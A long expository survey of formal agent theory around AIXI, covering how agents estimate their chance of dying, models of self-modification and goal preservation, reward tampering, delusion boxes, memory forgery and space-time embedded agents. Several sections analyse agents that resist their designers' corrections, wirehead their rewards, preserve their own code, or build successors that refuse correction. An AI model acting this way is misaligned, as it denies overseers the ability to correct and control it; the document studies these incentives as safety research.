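AIXI has to use its experience to estimate its chance of dying, and that experience is biased. For example, AIXI might start with equal weight on two environments and consider no others. In the risky environment, it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. In the safe environment, it gets the same percepts in the same proportions but never dies.

Each time the agent survives a step, the risky environment loses weight, because it gave the agent's percept only 0.9 times the probability that the safe environment did.

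| Steps survived | Weight of the risky environment | Estimated chance of dying on the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the environment is the risky one, the chance of dying on the next step is 10% in every row. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from that. According to *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the risky environment never gains weight relative to its safe twin. For any computable environment of this kind, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its actual path goes to zero, whatever the true chance is.

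The error affects fewer and fewer agents as it grows. Only about one agent in 200 would survive 50 steps at this level of risk, so most would die while they still gave the danger a fair amount of weight. But the survivors, which go on acting, would treat a dangerous habit as harmless because it had not killed them yet.

If AIXI avoids danger, however, it keeps believing that it could die. In the paper's example, AIXI always takes a perfectly safe action instead of jumping off a cliff. The risky environment and its safe twin predict the same percepts as long as AIXI doesn't jump, so their relative weights never change, and AIXI continues to believe that a jump might kill it. It becomes sure that it will live forever if it keeps acting as it does, but not that it would survive whatever it did.

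The robot with the rope is in a similar position. If it initially gives enough weight to the possibility that pulling the rope will kill it, it will not pull, and it will keep believing that the rope is dangerous. If it starts with a probability of one in a million, surviving the steps before the pull will not make it more careful. The missing probability lets AIXI represent its death and assign it a value, but the programs that stop after a pull must still be short enough to have a weight that affects its choice.

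### Missing probability as ignorance

The results about death depend on interpreting the missing probability as a chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter work out what follows from interpreting it as ignorance instead. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, with one distribution for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible futures.

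An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for turning them into one value. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities aren't additive. For the semimeasures in question, it equals the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives, so an agent using it assumes the worst about whatever it doesn't know.

If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst future gives a reward of 0 at every remaining step, so it has the same value as death. The two readings then both give the value function that AIXI normally uses, but they differ for other sets of rewards.

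The paper's earlier example has a safe action that earns 1 and a risky one that earns 2 but may end the interaction. Treating the gap as death made the safe policy worth 1 and the risky policy 2/3, so the agent plays safe. The pessimistic reading instead treats the gap as ignorance and assumes the worst possible future after it. Because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, that future still earns 1 at every step. This raises the value of the risky policy to 4/3, so the agent takes the risk.

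If the agent assumes the worst when it doesn't know what will happen, shifting the rewards also no longer makes it suicidal. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and ten steps remain. Living at 0.3 per step is worth 3, and the worst future after a gap is worth 0. If we subtract 1 from each reward, living is worth −7 and the worst future is worth −10. The agent prefers to live in both cases, by a margin of 3.

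This reading also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate both the environment's probabilities and a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, it can approximate the values from below too. The death reading, with the usual sum of rewards, can lose this property if some rewards are negative.

Despite these benefits, Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone is not a reason to expect the worst. They suggest looking for a well-justified way to redistribute the missing probability instead. The usual proposal is Solomonoff normalisation. An agent that used it could still give some probability to an endless run of zero rewards, but it would give none to receiving no further percepts.

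## Agents that can change their own policy or goals

An agent that foresees a change to its own program still has to decide whether it wants the change. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification, whatever those goals were. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a fault or a malicious suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, that would be about the worst thing that could happen by its present goal, because the agent would spend the rest of its existence working against what it now values.

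The argument assumes that the agent predicts what its changed self would do and judges that future by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues built both conditions into a mathematical model and showed that both are necessary for the argument.

### Actions that name a successor

In the first version of their model, every action has two parts:

aₜ = (bₜ, pₜ₊₁)

The world action bₜ goes to the environment, as in Hutter's loop. The name pₜ₊₁ specifies the policy that will choose the next action. A name could be the text of a program, which an interpreter turns into a policy. An agent that names its present policy leaves itself unchanged. The model lets the agent make any change it can name at any step, which is far more freedom than a real machine would have. A guarantee that holds for such an agent also covers agents with fewer options.

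The model needs names for policies because actions cannot contain arbitrary policies. Suppose that every policy had a name. For each name p, take the one-step history in which the agent has just chosen p, with the world action and percept held fixed. Now define a policy D that, after each of these histories, takes a different world action from the one that the policy named p would take. D differs from every named policy, so it has no name, which contradicts the assumption. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting. A policy assigns an action to every history, and every action includes a name, so there are always more policies than names.

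This would be a problem if the best policy had no name. They prove that an optimal policy can always be given one, although adding a name gives the agent another action and so slightly changes the problem.

In the second version, the action specifies the agent's next utility function instead of its next policy. A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and AIXI's goal is the special case in which the score is the latest reward. Changing the utility function changes the policy indirectly, because the agent's next version acts to maximise the new function. The paper gives the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that permanently sets the agent's utility to 1, whatever happens on the board.

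### Whose goal, and whose policy?

Should the agent type the command? That depends on which utility function scores the future and on which policy the agent expects to act in it. Let uₜ be the present utility function, uₜ₊₁ the one the action installs, π the present policy and πₜ₊₁ its successor. E stands for the average over the next percept, and γ is the discount factor, by which utility shrinks for every step of delay. Everitt and colleagues define three ways to value an action:

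Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)]

Realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]

V is the value of everything after this step. The ignorant and realistic agents keep using uₜ to calculate it, while the hedonistic agent scores each later step with the utility function it will have at that step.

| Agent | Goal that judges the future | Policy assumed to act in it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Either (the definition uses the present one) |
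| Ignorant | The present one | The present one |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one |

Suppose γ is 0.9, so that a utility of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The chess agent's present policy yields a utility of 0.6 per step, measured by its original goal. After the command, every move satisfies the new goal equally well, so the agent has no reason to play properly, and its careless moves yield only 0.1 per step by the original goal.

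| Agent | Value of switching | Value of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 6 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 | 6 | Refuses |

The realistic agent's 1.5 comes from one last step of good chess followed by a lifetime of careless chess worth 1 in total. The last step is good because the present policy still picks the move that accompanies the command. Measured by the original goal, any agent that switches gets 1.5, whatever it expected.

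### Three theorems

The chess example is one case of a general result. Theorem 14 in the paper states that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to install the utility function that gives 1 to everything, since no function can score more than 1 per step. The agent's behavior after that is less certain. It may not care whether anyone shuts it down. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and could be hard to stop.

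By Theorem 15, two policies have the same ignorant value if they send the same world actions and differ only in the successor they name at some step. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore install any successor, including a policy equivalent to a wrecked computer. It has no incentive to harm itself, but its value calculation doesn't penalize doing so.

Theorem 16 is the positive result. Suppose that a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy π₁. Then, after every history h that the agent actually produces, the policy πₜ then in charge satisfies

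Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where Q₁ is the realistic value according to the original utility function. The agent may rewrite itself many times, but each new policy chooses actions as good as those the original would have chosen.

The proof is by induction on time steps. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy in charge at step t still chooses optimally but names a successor that would make a mistake after some percept e′. It could have taken the same world action and named the original policy instead. The percepts would have had the same probabilities, because in this model the choice of successor does not affect the environment. After e′, the faulty successor is worth strictly less than the original policy, and after any other percept it is worth at most as much. Since the agent gives every percept nonzero probability, naming the faulty successor has a strictly lower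 expected value, so an optimal choice would not have named it. The policy at step t + 1 therefore also chooses optimally.

Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because the realistic value is just the original utility that the agent can actually expect. They also prove that a chain of successors has the same realistic value as one fixed rule for choosing world actions. The argument that AIXI has no use for rewriting itself uses the same combined rule, but here the model makes rewriting possible. Under the theorem, a realistic agent may still rewrite itself by swapping one optimal policy for another.

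### Where AIXI fits

Plain AIXI most resembles the ignorant agent. This is an inference, because the three definitions do not strictly apply to AIXI, which has no action that names a successor. But Everitt and colleagues remark that agents with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant, and Wyeth and Hutter stress that AIXI has such a view. AIXI's formula also uses the same goal and the same maximisation for every later step.

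However, AIXI only partly resembles the ignorant agent in the model. In the earlier terminal example, AIXI refuses the new program if it gives enough weight to the takeover hypothesis, just as a realistic agent would. The ignorant agent cannot refuse on these grounds, because the model assumes that its predictions never depend on the modifications it has made.

AIXI can also behave more like the hedonistic agent if the program that calculates its rewards is part of its environment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that, in this arrangement, a standard reinforcement learner, which maximises the rewards it observes, may have a reason to rewrite that program. AIXI also counts whatever reward it receives. Rewriting the program would be wireheading, not self-modification, but the calculation resembles the hedonistic agent's comparison of 10 with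 6.

### Hibbard's earlier proof

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) formalised goal preservation before Everitt and colleagues did. It defined policies that return both an action and the policy to use next, in order to check that an agent with no wish to deceive itself about its observations would not adopt goals that favoured self-deception. Hibbard proved that the optimal policy of this kind never changes itself, provided that the discount factor is constant, the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

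Hibbard's result depends heavily on the last condition, which settles every tie in favour of staying the same. His reason, which seems reasonable, is that an agent would not go to the effort of modifying itself for no gain. In the chess example, the ignorant agent values switching and staying at 6 each, so under Hibbard's rule it makes the right choice and stays, without having noticed the danger. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result does hold for ignorant agents, but that it shows only that *some* optimal policy avoids self-modification. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however it breaks ties, so it gives a designer a guarantee that Hibbard's result does not.

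Omohundro's slides *Minds Making Minds* (2011) also present goal preservation as a theorem, and assume that self-modification reduces utility. A small reduction breaks ties the same way as Hibbard's rule. It would be enough to keep an ignorant agent from rewriting itself at random, but not from accepting a harmful rewrite that came with a small reward.

### When changing goals pays

Omohundro's talk lists three circumstances in which an agent would want to change its utility function. The first is when its goal refers to itself, such as maximising the time for which the agent's stored utility function has the value zero. The second is when the utility function takes up a lot of storage and the agent would gain by deleting the parts it never expects to use. The third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is when the agent would benefit from a commitment. It adds a desire for revenge to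 its goals and shows this to its rivals, who then leave it alone.

None of these can happen in the 2016 model, which assumes modification independence, meaning that neither the agent's predictions nor any of its possible utility functions depend on past modifications. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* divides this assumption into three conditions on an agent's reward function, and Omohundro's exceptions show how the first two can fail. The function must be *private*, meaning that it has no direct effect on the world, so it cannot use up scarce memory or frighten rivals. It must be *state-based*, meaning that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which function the agent has stored. The self-referring goal violates this condition. The function must also be *uninformative* about what will happen next. This fails if, for example, the agent could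 learn something useful from a user's reaction to a changed function.

An agent can gain a lot by committing itself to a new goal. Suppose that rivals will attack the agent, reducing its utility from 0.6 a step to 0.3, unless they see that it has a vengeful goal. Pursuing that goal would reduce its utility only slightly, to 0.55 a step. Judging by its *present* goal, the agent expects a total of about 5.5 if it changes and 3 if it does not, so a realistic agent would change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced AI might alter its goals to bargain, make promises and threats, or resist blackmail. For this to work, others would have to be able to see at least part of its utility function.

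Pressure can also lead an agent to change its goals, without any strategy on its part. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would prefer a partial change of goals to destruction. So the drive to preserve goals results from a calculation, which can also favor changing them.

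### What else the guarantee assumes

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and how. If the chess agent thinks the faulty command only saves the game, the realistic value function does not protect it. Everitt and colleagues call for a version in which the agent has to learn these consequences. Learning them safely will probably be the hard part, for the same reason that AIXI has trouble learning about anvils.

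In both versions of the model, the agent can change its policy or its goal but not the way it learns. Hibbard defends this restriction by arguing that an agent cannot use its present predictions to find out that a different way of predicting would be more accurate. It has to look back at its history, which ordinary learning already does.

This is a good defence for an agent that, like AIXI, starts with every hypothesis it could need, but a limited machine may have to edit its own learning system. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Wang and colleagues showing that edits that raise expected utility can destroy the conditions for later learning. If an agent keeps enlarging or reshaping the range of hypotheses it can fit, a finite number of corrections may no longer teach it anything general. Such an agent could approve an edit based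 on its present beliefs and lose the means of discovering that those beliefs were wrong.

Finally, the theorem covers only histories that the agent produces. Suppose the chess agent always opens by moving its king's pawn. It could install a successor that plays perfectly after that opening and resigns after any other, and by its own calculation it would lose nothing. But if a glitch then moved a different pawn, the theorem would not cover the next move. This gap seems to matter much more for a machine that sometimes errs than for an agent that never does.

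### Resistance to correction

The realistic agent protects a bad goal as carefully as a good one. Suppose the chess agent's designers find a mistake in its utility function, and an agent with the corrected function would earn only 0.1 per step under the old one. The agent again expects 1.5 units of utility if it allows the change and 6 if it prevents it. It would therefore give up almost 4.5 units to stop its designers from correcting the mistake, just as it would to stop a bug from changing the function.

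Everitt and colleagues mention two related problems. A realistic agent designed to learn its goal gradually by updating its utility function will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. An agent made to explore more than it calculates is best, for instance by Thompson sampling, may remove the exploration. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015) finds a similar conflict in a design that periodically updates which human values it uses but chooses each action by the values of one fixed time. Such an agent may act to delete its own updating rule.

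*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the options with a small grid world, in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the reward function is corrected. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on either of two squares.

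| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Makes both objects pay, then collects both |
| Realistic | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Plans as if its present goal will always be in charge | Does not avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended goal | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

The agent in the third row calculates much as an ignorant agent does, but by design. It may know that its goal can change, but it ignores this when it plans, so it has no reason to prevent or cause the change. It therefore will not protect its goal from accidental changes either. Whether to protect the goal depends on whether designers worry more about accidents or about being unable to correct their own mistakes. The paper cites analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes,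 while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns the value of the actions it actually takes, may take them into account.

The agent in the fourth row avoids the dilemma if it can trust the user's correction and the correction has no other effects on the world. Another approach is to change the goal itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a goal interruptible if it gives the agent no incentive to preserve it and makes the same actions optimal whether or not an update might arrive through a designated channel. For agents that build other agents, the paper adds that a goal is recursively corrigible only if any agents it gives a reason to create also have goals of this kind. Without this condition, an agent could accept every correction to itself but build a successor that has its old goal and accepts no corrections. The paper also guards against giving the agent an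 incentive to change its goal deliberately.

### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 is about perfect maximisers. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that fall slightly short because they choose actions that are not quite the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, make slightly wrong predictions, or discount the future too steeply. They measured how much value such an agent can lose from step t onwards, without discounting the loss back to the start.

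| Imperfection | Upper limit on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε worse than the best | The smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1: 0.1 at step 1, 0.8 at step 21, 10 from step 45 |
| Utility wrong by up to ε a step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01: 0.2 |
| Predictions wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01: 1.7 |
| Discounting too steep | Depends on both discount factors | Right factor 0.99, agent uses 0.9: about 87 out of 100 |

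Only the loss from imperfect choices grows with time, and it grows exponentially until it reaches the maximum possible. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 10 that begins at step 45 counts for less than 0.1 at step 1, so an agent whose first choice may be 0.1 short of the best can install a successor that leads to this loss. Tětek and colleagues construct such a case, in which one action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. Each policy in a long chain specifies the next. With these numbers, the first 44 policies take the good action and all the later ones take the bad action. The loss is less than 0.1 when discounted to step 1, but the agent earns nothing from step 45 on.

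The limit also applies only to the average over possible percepts. The same agent could install a successor that fails completely after a first percept that has a 1% probability, because the expected loss is only 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. A user who gets that percept would then face total failure at step 2.

The other three imperfections do not build up, because the agent still maximises perfectly by its own standards. Each successor it installs is optimal according to the same slightly mistaken knowledge, so the error does not grow from one successor to the next. These agents lose no more than they would if they could not modify themselves. Their loss stays constant, but it can be large. The impatient agent in the table can lose 87% of the attainable value from the start.

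The exponential result is a problem if the designers use discounting only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute. If they really care less about the distant future, by the same factor as the agent, they lose at most ε. The decline is slower for a more patient agent. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the worst case takes almost 700 steps to reach the maximum loss.

The contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves also depends on the assumption that the original program, if left alone, would stay within ε of the best after *every* history. A fixed policy that only had to be within ε at the first step could have the same collapse at step 45 written into it from the start. Self-modification allows a program that would have stayed reliable to replace itself with one that will not. Tětek and colleagues stress that this is a worst case and that imperfect agents need not decline so badly.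 They leave open whether an agent that understood its own fallibility would be more reluctant to change.

Setting ε to zero recovers Theorem 16 with a shorter proof, but the result holds only with probability one. It can fail if a successor acts badly after a percept the agent considered impossible. The 2016 paper rules this out by giving every percept some probability. No machine can set ε to zero for AIXI, because a computable approximation falls short of AIXI's value by some margin. The harmlessness theorem would therefore not apply to the approximation, even if its designers gave it a realistic value function.

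Both papers also assume that the agent chooses its successor separately from its world action. Tětek and colleagues note that without a clear boundary between agent and environment, it may be impossible to define which events count as self-modification. For example, a robot can change itself using only world actions if it persuades its operator to install an update.

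## Agents whose code is part of the environment

In both self-modification models from the last section, the agent's choice of successor does not affect what the environment does next. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped this assumption in papers from 2011 and 2012. They first let the environment read the agent's code, then let it write the code, and finally made it run the code.

### An environment that can read the code

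Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, split an AIXI-like agent into a program and an oracle. The program is a text that exists in the world and can change. The oracle is an imaginary device that instantly finishes any computation, even an infinite one. At each step the oracle runs the program on the history so far, and the program outputs a pair (a, c), where a is the next action and c is the program to run at the next step. If the program outputs nothing valid, the agent takes a default action and keeps its program.

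The agent's first program chooses the pair with the highest value

V(h, a, c) = Σ_e ρ(e | h, a) · [w · u(h′) + V(h′, c(h′))]

Here ρ is a mixture of environments such as ξ, and h′ is the history h extended by a and e. The function u scores h′ by the agent's present goal, w is the weight on that step, and c(h′) is the pair that the new program would output next. AIXI's formula has a maximum where this one has c(h′). Like the realistic agents of the last section, this agent works out what its successor would do and judges the result by its present goal. As long as nobody else can see its code, it never needs to change its program, because it can simulate any better program and take the same action.

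Orseau and Ring then make c, as well as a, an input to the environment, so percepts can depend on the code. They test the agent with an offer they call the Simpleton Gambit. A famous scientist you trust completely proposes an operation that will make you happy for ever but as intelligent as a stone, with a small chance that it will go wrong. The agent's version of the operation is to install a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and never changes itself.

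The offer takes a different form for each of four kinds of agent.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it gets for becoming a simpleton | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each percept | Full reward for ever | Accepts |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal once, the sooner the better | A goal it cannot reach otherwise | Accepts for some goals |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction | Percepts that are easy to predict | Accepts if it knows its environment; unclear if it has to learn |
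| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Complex percepts in place of dull ones | Accepts |

The goal-seeking agent tries the alternatives first because it has to learn that nothing else works. It is unclear whether the prediction-seeking agent accepts, because it may not need the operation. If the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent makes only about 100 mistakes before it predicts well without the operation. The knowledge-seeking agent accepts after it has learned nearly everything it can learn unmodified. It accepts even though a simpleton can't use new knowledge, because its utility depends only on how many hypotheses its percepts rule out.

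A fifth kind, the survival agent, gets one unit of utility for each step on which its code is still the original. It refuses to become a simpleton in any environment, since it would then get no more utility.

The agents that accept are not making a mistake by their own standards. The theorem that realistic agents modify themselves harmlessly does not apply here, because the environment reacts to the new code. If the environment rewards foolish code, an agent that maximises its present goal may choose to adopt it.

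Orseau and Ring call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments", because proofs would take much more formalism and space. The argument about the reward-seeking agent depends on the large assumption that the agent already gives enough weight to the offer being genuine. As with the anvil, the agent cannot test the offer safely, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the scientist's record.

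The gambit also undermines the usual measure of success. An agent that always refuses misses the reward if the offer is genuine, and one that accepts may be stuck without reward if it is not, so no reward-seeking agent does well in every environment. Theorists normally count a learner's mistakes by comparing its actions with those that an agent that knows the environment would take after the same history. But if the learner becomes a simpleton on the first step, the informed agent must become one too to share that history. The two then act identically, and the learner is counted as making no mistakes. Orseau and Ring looked for a better measure and found none without problems of its own.

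### The delusion box

This paper appeared next to its sequel, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). The sequel begins with agents whose code cannot change but whose inputs can. Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, which uses the program to turn the world's percept into the one the agent receives. At first, the box passes everything on unchanged. It stands for any shortcut that alters the agent's inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers rewards. Using the box is therefore wireheading rather than self-modification.

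A reward-seeking agent can set the box to give the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the share of its weight on environments that contain a working box, and r its average reward per step if it leaves the box alone. Its expected reward per step is then

with the box: at least P · 1

without the box: at most P · r + (1 − P) · 1

The first is certain to be larger once P > Pr + 1 − P, which rearranges to

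P > 1/(2 − r)

The agent uses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists if r is 0.5, or 91% sure if r is 0.9. The same inequality gives the confidence at which a reward-seeking agent accepts the Simpleton Gambit.

The algebra is exact for the worst case, in which an agent without a box would earn nothing by trying to use one and full reward by not trying. The agent may start trying much sooner, because the box, unlike the gambit, is reversible. Suppose r is 0.5 in every environment, 1,000 steps remain, and one step is enough to show whether the box works. The agent loses half a unit of reward if the test fails and gains 500 if it succeeds, so the test is worthwhile even if the chance of success is only about one in a thousand.

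The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because its goal is a condition on its observations, which the box can display. Its utility halves with every step of delay. If the box can satisfy the goal in three steps and reaching it without the box would take ten, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent sets the box to produce something predictable. Both agents have to replace their observations to do this, so they can no longer see the world, whereas a reward-seeking agent only has to overwrite one number and can still see it.

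The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explains that an agent cannot fake new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into its own inputs. The argument in Ring and Orseau's paper covers an agent that knows its environment, but they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

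That conclusion seems too strong. The knowledge-seeking agent accepts the Simpleton Gambit, and nothing in its goal makes it do what its designers want. Orseau also acknowledged to Muehlhauser that the 2011 version works only in deterministic environments. In environments that involve chance, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television for ever, which one could call a delusion too. Orseau was then finishing a version for such environments with Lattimore and Hutter.

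Another response, Hibbard's, is to define utility on the agent's model of the environment instead of on its percepts, so that a false percept has no value in itself. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI and classifies the opportunities for wireheading that arise as an agent becomes more embedded.

### An environment that can write the code

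An agent that cannot die risks nothing by using the delusion box. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau add the risk of death by giving the environment write access to the agent's code. The agent still proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program the oracle runs. It may install the proposal, damage it or replace it.

The environment can now threaten the survival agent. The agent explores as far as it safely can, because knowing its environment helps it avoid threats, but in some environments it permanently stops exploring. Suppose one action erases the agent's code for a step and the environment then restores it. Once the agent gives this hypothesis enough weight, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless or even useful. Ring and Orseau take this argument from Orseau's proof that AIXI stops exploring.

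A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau show this for a special case with only two possible programs: the agent's original program, and a simpleton that keeps itself in place and sets the box to give no reward. The box supplies the agent's rewards, but the agent can still see the true state of the world.

| Program in charge | Reward | Utility of a survival agent |
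|---|---|---|
| Original, acting optimally | 1, from the box | 1 |
| Simpleton | 0 | 0 |

The two columns match, and both agents weight future steps in the same way, so the same actions are best for both. A reward-seeking agent that knows its environment therefore acts as if its only aim were to preserve its code. This motive arises because the agent has first tampered with its inputs. Once the box supplies full reward, the agent's future reward depends only on preserving the program that keeps the box running.

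The argument is close to a proof for informed agents in this special case. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent ends up behaving the same way, but they don't show it.

The result also depends on the choice of simpleton. Suppose there were a third program, equally simple, that only ever sets the box to 1. In a world without threats it would earn full reward forever, so the reward-seeking agent would lose nothing by turning into it, while the survival agent would still refuse. The reward-seeking agent therefore protects its own code only where it needs intelligence to keep its supply of reward safe.

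The other agents face harder choices. A prediction-seeking agent that hides behind its box cannot see danger coming, but if it looks at the world, it makes prediction errors. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats before turning to the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to stay intact to pursue its goal, but it doesn't become a survival agent, because survival alone doesn't achieve that goal.

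### An environment that can write the memory

An agent's choices depend on its record of the past as well as its code. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) keeps the code fixed and lets the environment rewrite the agent's history. The paper proves some of its claims and only argues for others.

The first theorem is that an agent can sometimes prove that its memory is false. It works out what it would have done after each recorded observation, and if the record shows a different action, the record has been altered. The second theorem is that this check misses many alterations. An environment can repeatedly let the agent act for ten steps, delete the last five from its memory and change the last observation that remains. The actions in the record still match the agent's policy. After 1,000 steps, the agent remembers about 500, and the environment has altered its memory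 about 100 times.

A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but it would not expose a complete forgery of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can deceive prediction-seeking and reward-seeking agents in this way infinitely often, because in some environments these agents settle into behaviour that a program can predict. The forger then knows which actions to write into the false record. A knowledge-seeking agent should be harder to fool because nobody can keep predicting its actions. Orseau and Ring admit a gap in this last argument, since a forger might be able to transform a real history into a false one without predicting anything.

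The third theorem departs furthest from AIXI's original setting, where some deterministic policy is always optimal. Suppose an agent has two actions, L and R. The environment records which one the agent takes on the second step, then resets the agent's memory to its state just before that choice. From then on, repeating the recorded action earns 0 and leads to the same reset, while the other action earns 1. A deterministic agent with the same memory makes the same choice, so it earns 0 forever. An agent that flips a coin at every step earns 1 about half the time.

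An agent that knows its memory may be false can't be sure how old it is. Orseau and Ring suggest how it might calculate the probability that its memory is in a given state m. For an agent that only watches a deterministic, computable environment, they define

P(m) = Σ_q w(q) · (1/Γ) · Σ_t γₜ

where the second sum covers only the steps t at which environment q puts the memory into state m, γₜ is the discount weight on step t, and Γ is the sum of all the weights. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an environment that produces m at steps 1 and 3 contributes 5/8 of its prior weight. The discounting keeps the sum finite when a memory recurs endlessly, but it also makes early steps more probable for no better reason than that.

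### An environment that runs the agent

In all these models, the oracle is still outside the world. Orseau and Ring remove it in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. Their first step, which they call space embedding, is to put the agent's code and memory in the environment. The environment no longer needs to send separate percepts, because it can write information directly into the agent. For any agent, some environment discriminates against it by giving it a reward of 0 at every step and every other agent a reward of 1, so no reward-seeking agent can match every other agent in every environment, even in the long run.

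Next, they let the environment do the computing as well. Write sₜ for the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. The best agent is the starting text s₁, of at most l bits, with the highest value V(s₁), where

V(s₁…sₜ₋₁) = Σ_sₜ ρ(sₜ | s₁…sₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(s₁…sₜ) + V(s₁…sₜ)]

Here ρ gives the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into sₜ, u assigns a utility to the sequence so far, and γₜ is the weight on that step. The equation has no actions or percepts, and no maximum inside the sum, whereas AIXI's formula has one at every step. The programmers choose s₁, and the laws of the world determine everything after that. The equation needs no limit on computing time, because the agent gets whatever computation its surroundings provide. The limit of l bits represents how much code the programmers are prepared to write.

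Orseau and Ring picture the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes. The agent starts as the text on one tape, which the machine reads and writes like any other.

They also describe an agent in a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", stays intact. Small moving patterns called gliders may hit the heart and destroy it. Suppose a stationary heart has a 10% chance of being destroyed at each step, and one with machinery for dodging has a 1% chance. The stationary heart lasts 10 steps on average and the dodging one lasts 100, so the dodging design is better if it fits within l bits. The agent may soon drift away from its original cells or spread until it has no clear edge.

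The paper claims that an agent of this kind can in principle predict changes to its own code, such as an upgrade by its human owners, and that neither AIXI nor AIXItl can. This is correct in the narrow sense that neither definition can express replacing the rule that chooses the actions. But the claim is too strong if it means that AIXI cannot foresee the consequences of an upgrade, because in the earlier terminal example AIXI could expect a new program to take over the robot. Orseau told Muehlhauser that even a traditional agent can in some sense predict its own death if it treats its body, but not its brain, as part of the environment.

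Space-time embedding also leaves a problem for whoever writes s₁. An embedded agent changes its environment whenever it computes, so predicting the consequences of its actions involves predicting its own calculations. Orseau and Ring avoid this difficulty by ranking all possible starting texts from outside and taking the best, whether or not it reasons about itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider the framework a better fit for the real world than the traditional one. But they show, in a model based on formal logic, that one naive design puts off an important task for ever because at each step it relies on its next version to do it.

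### Does the model assume too little?

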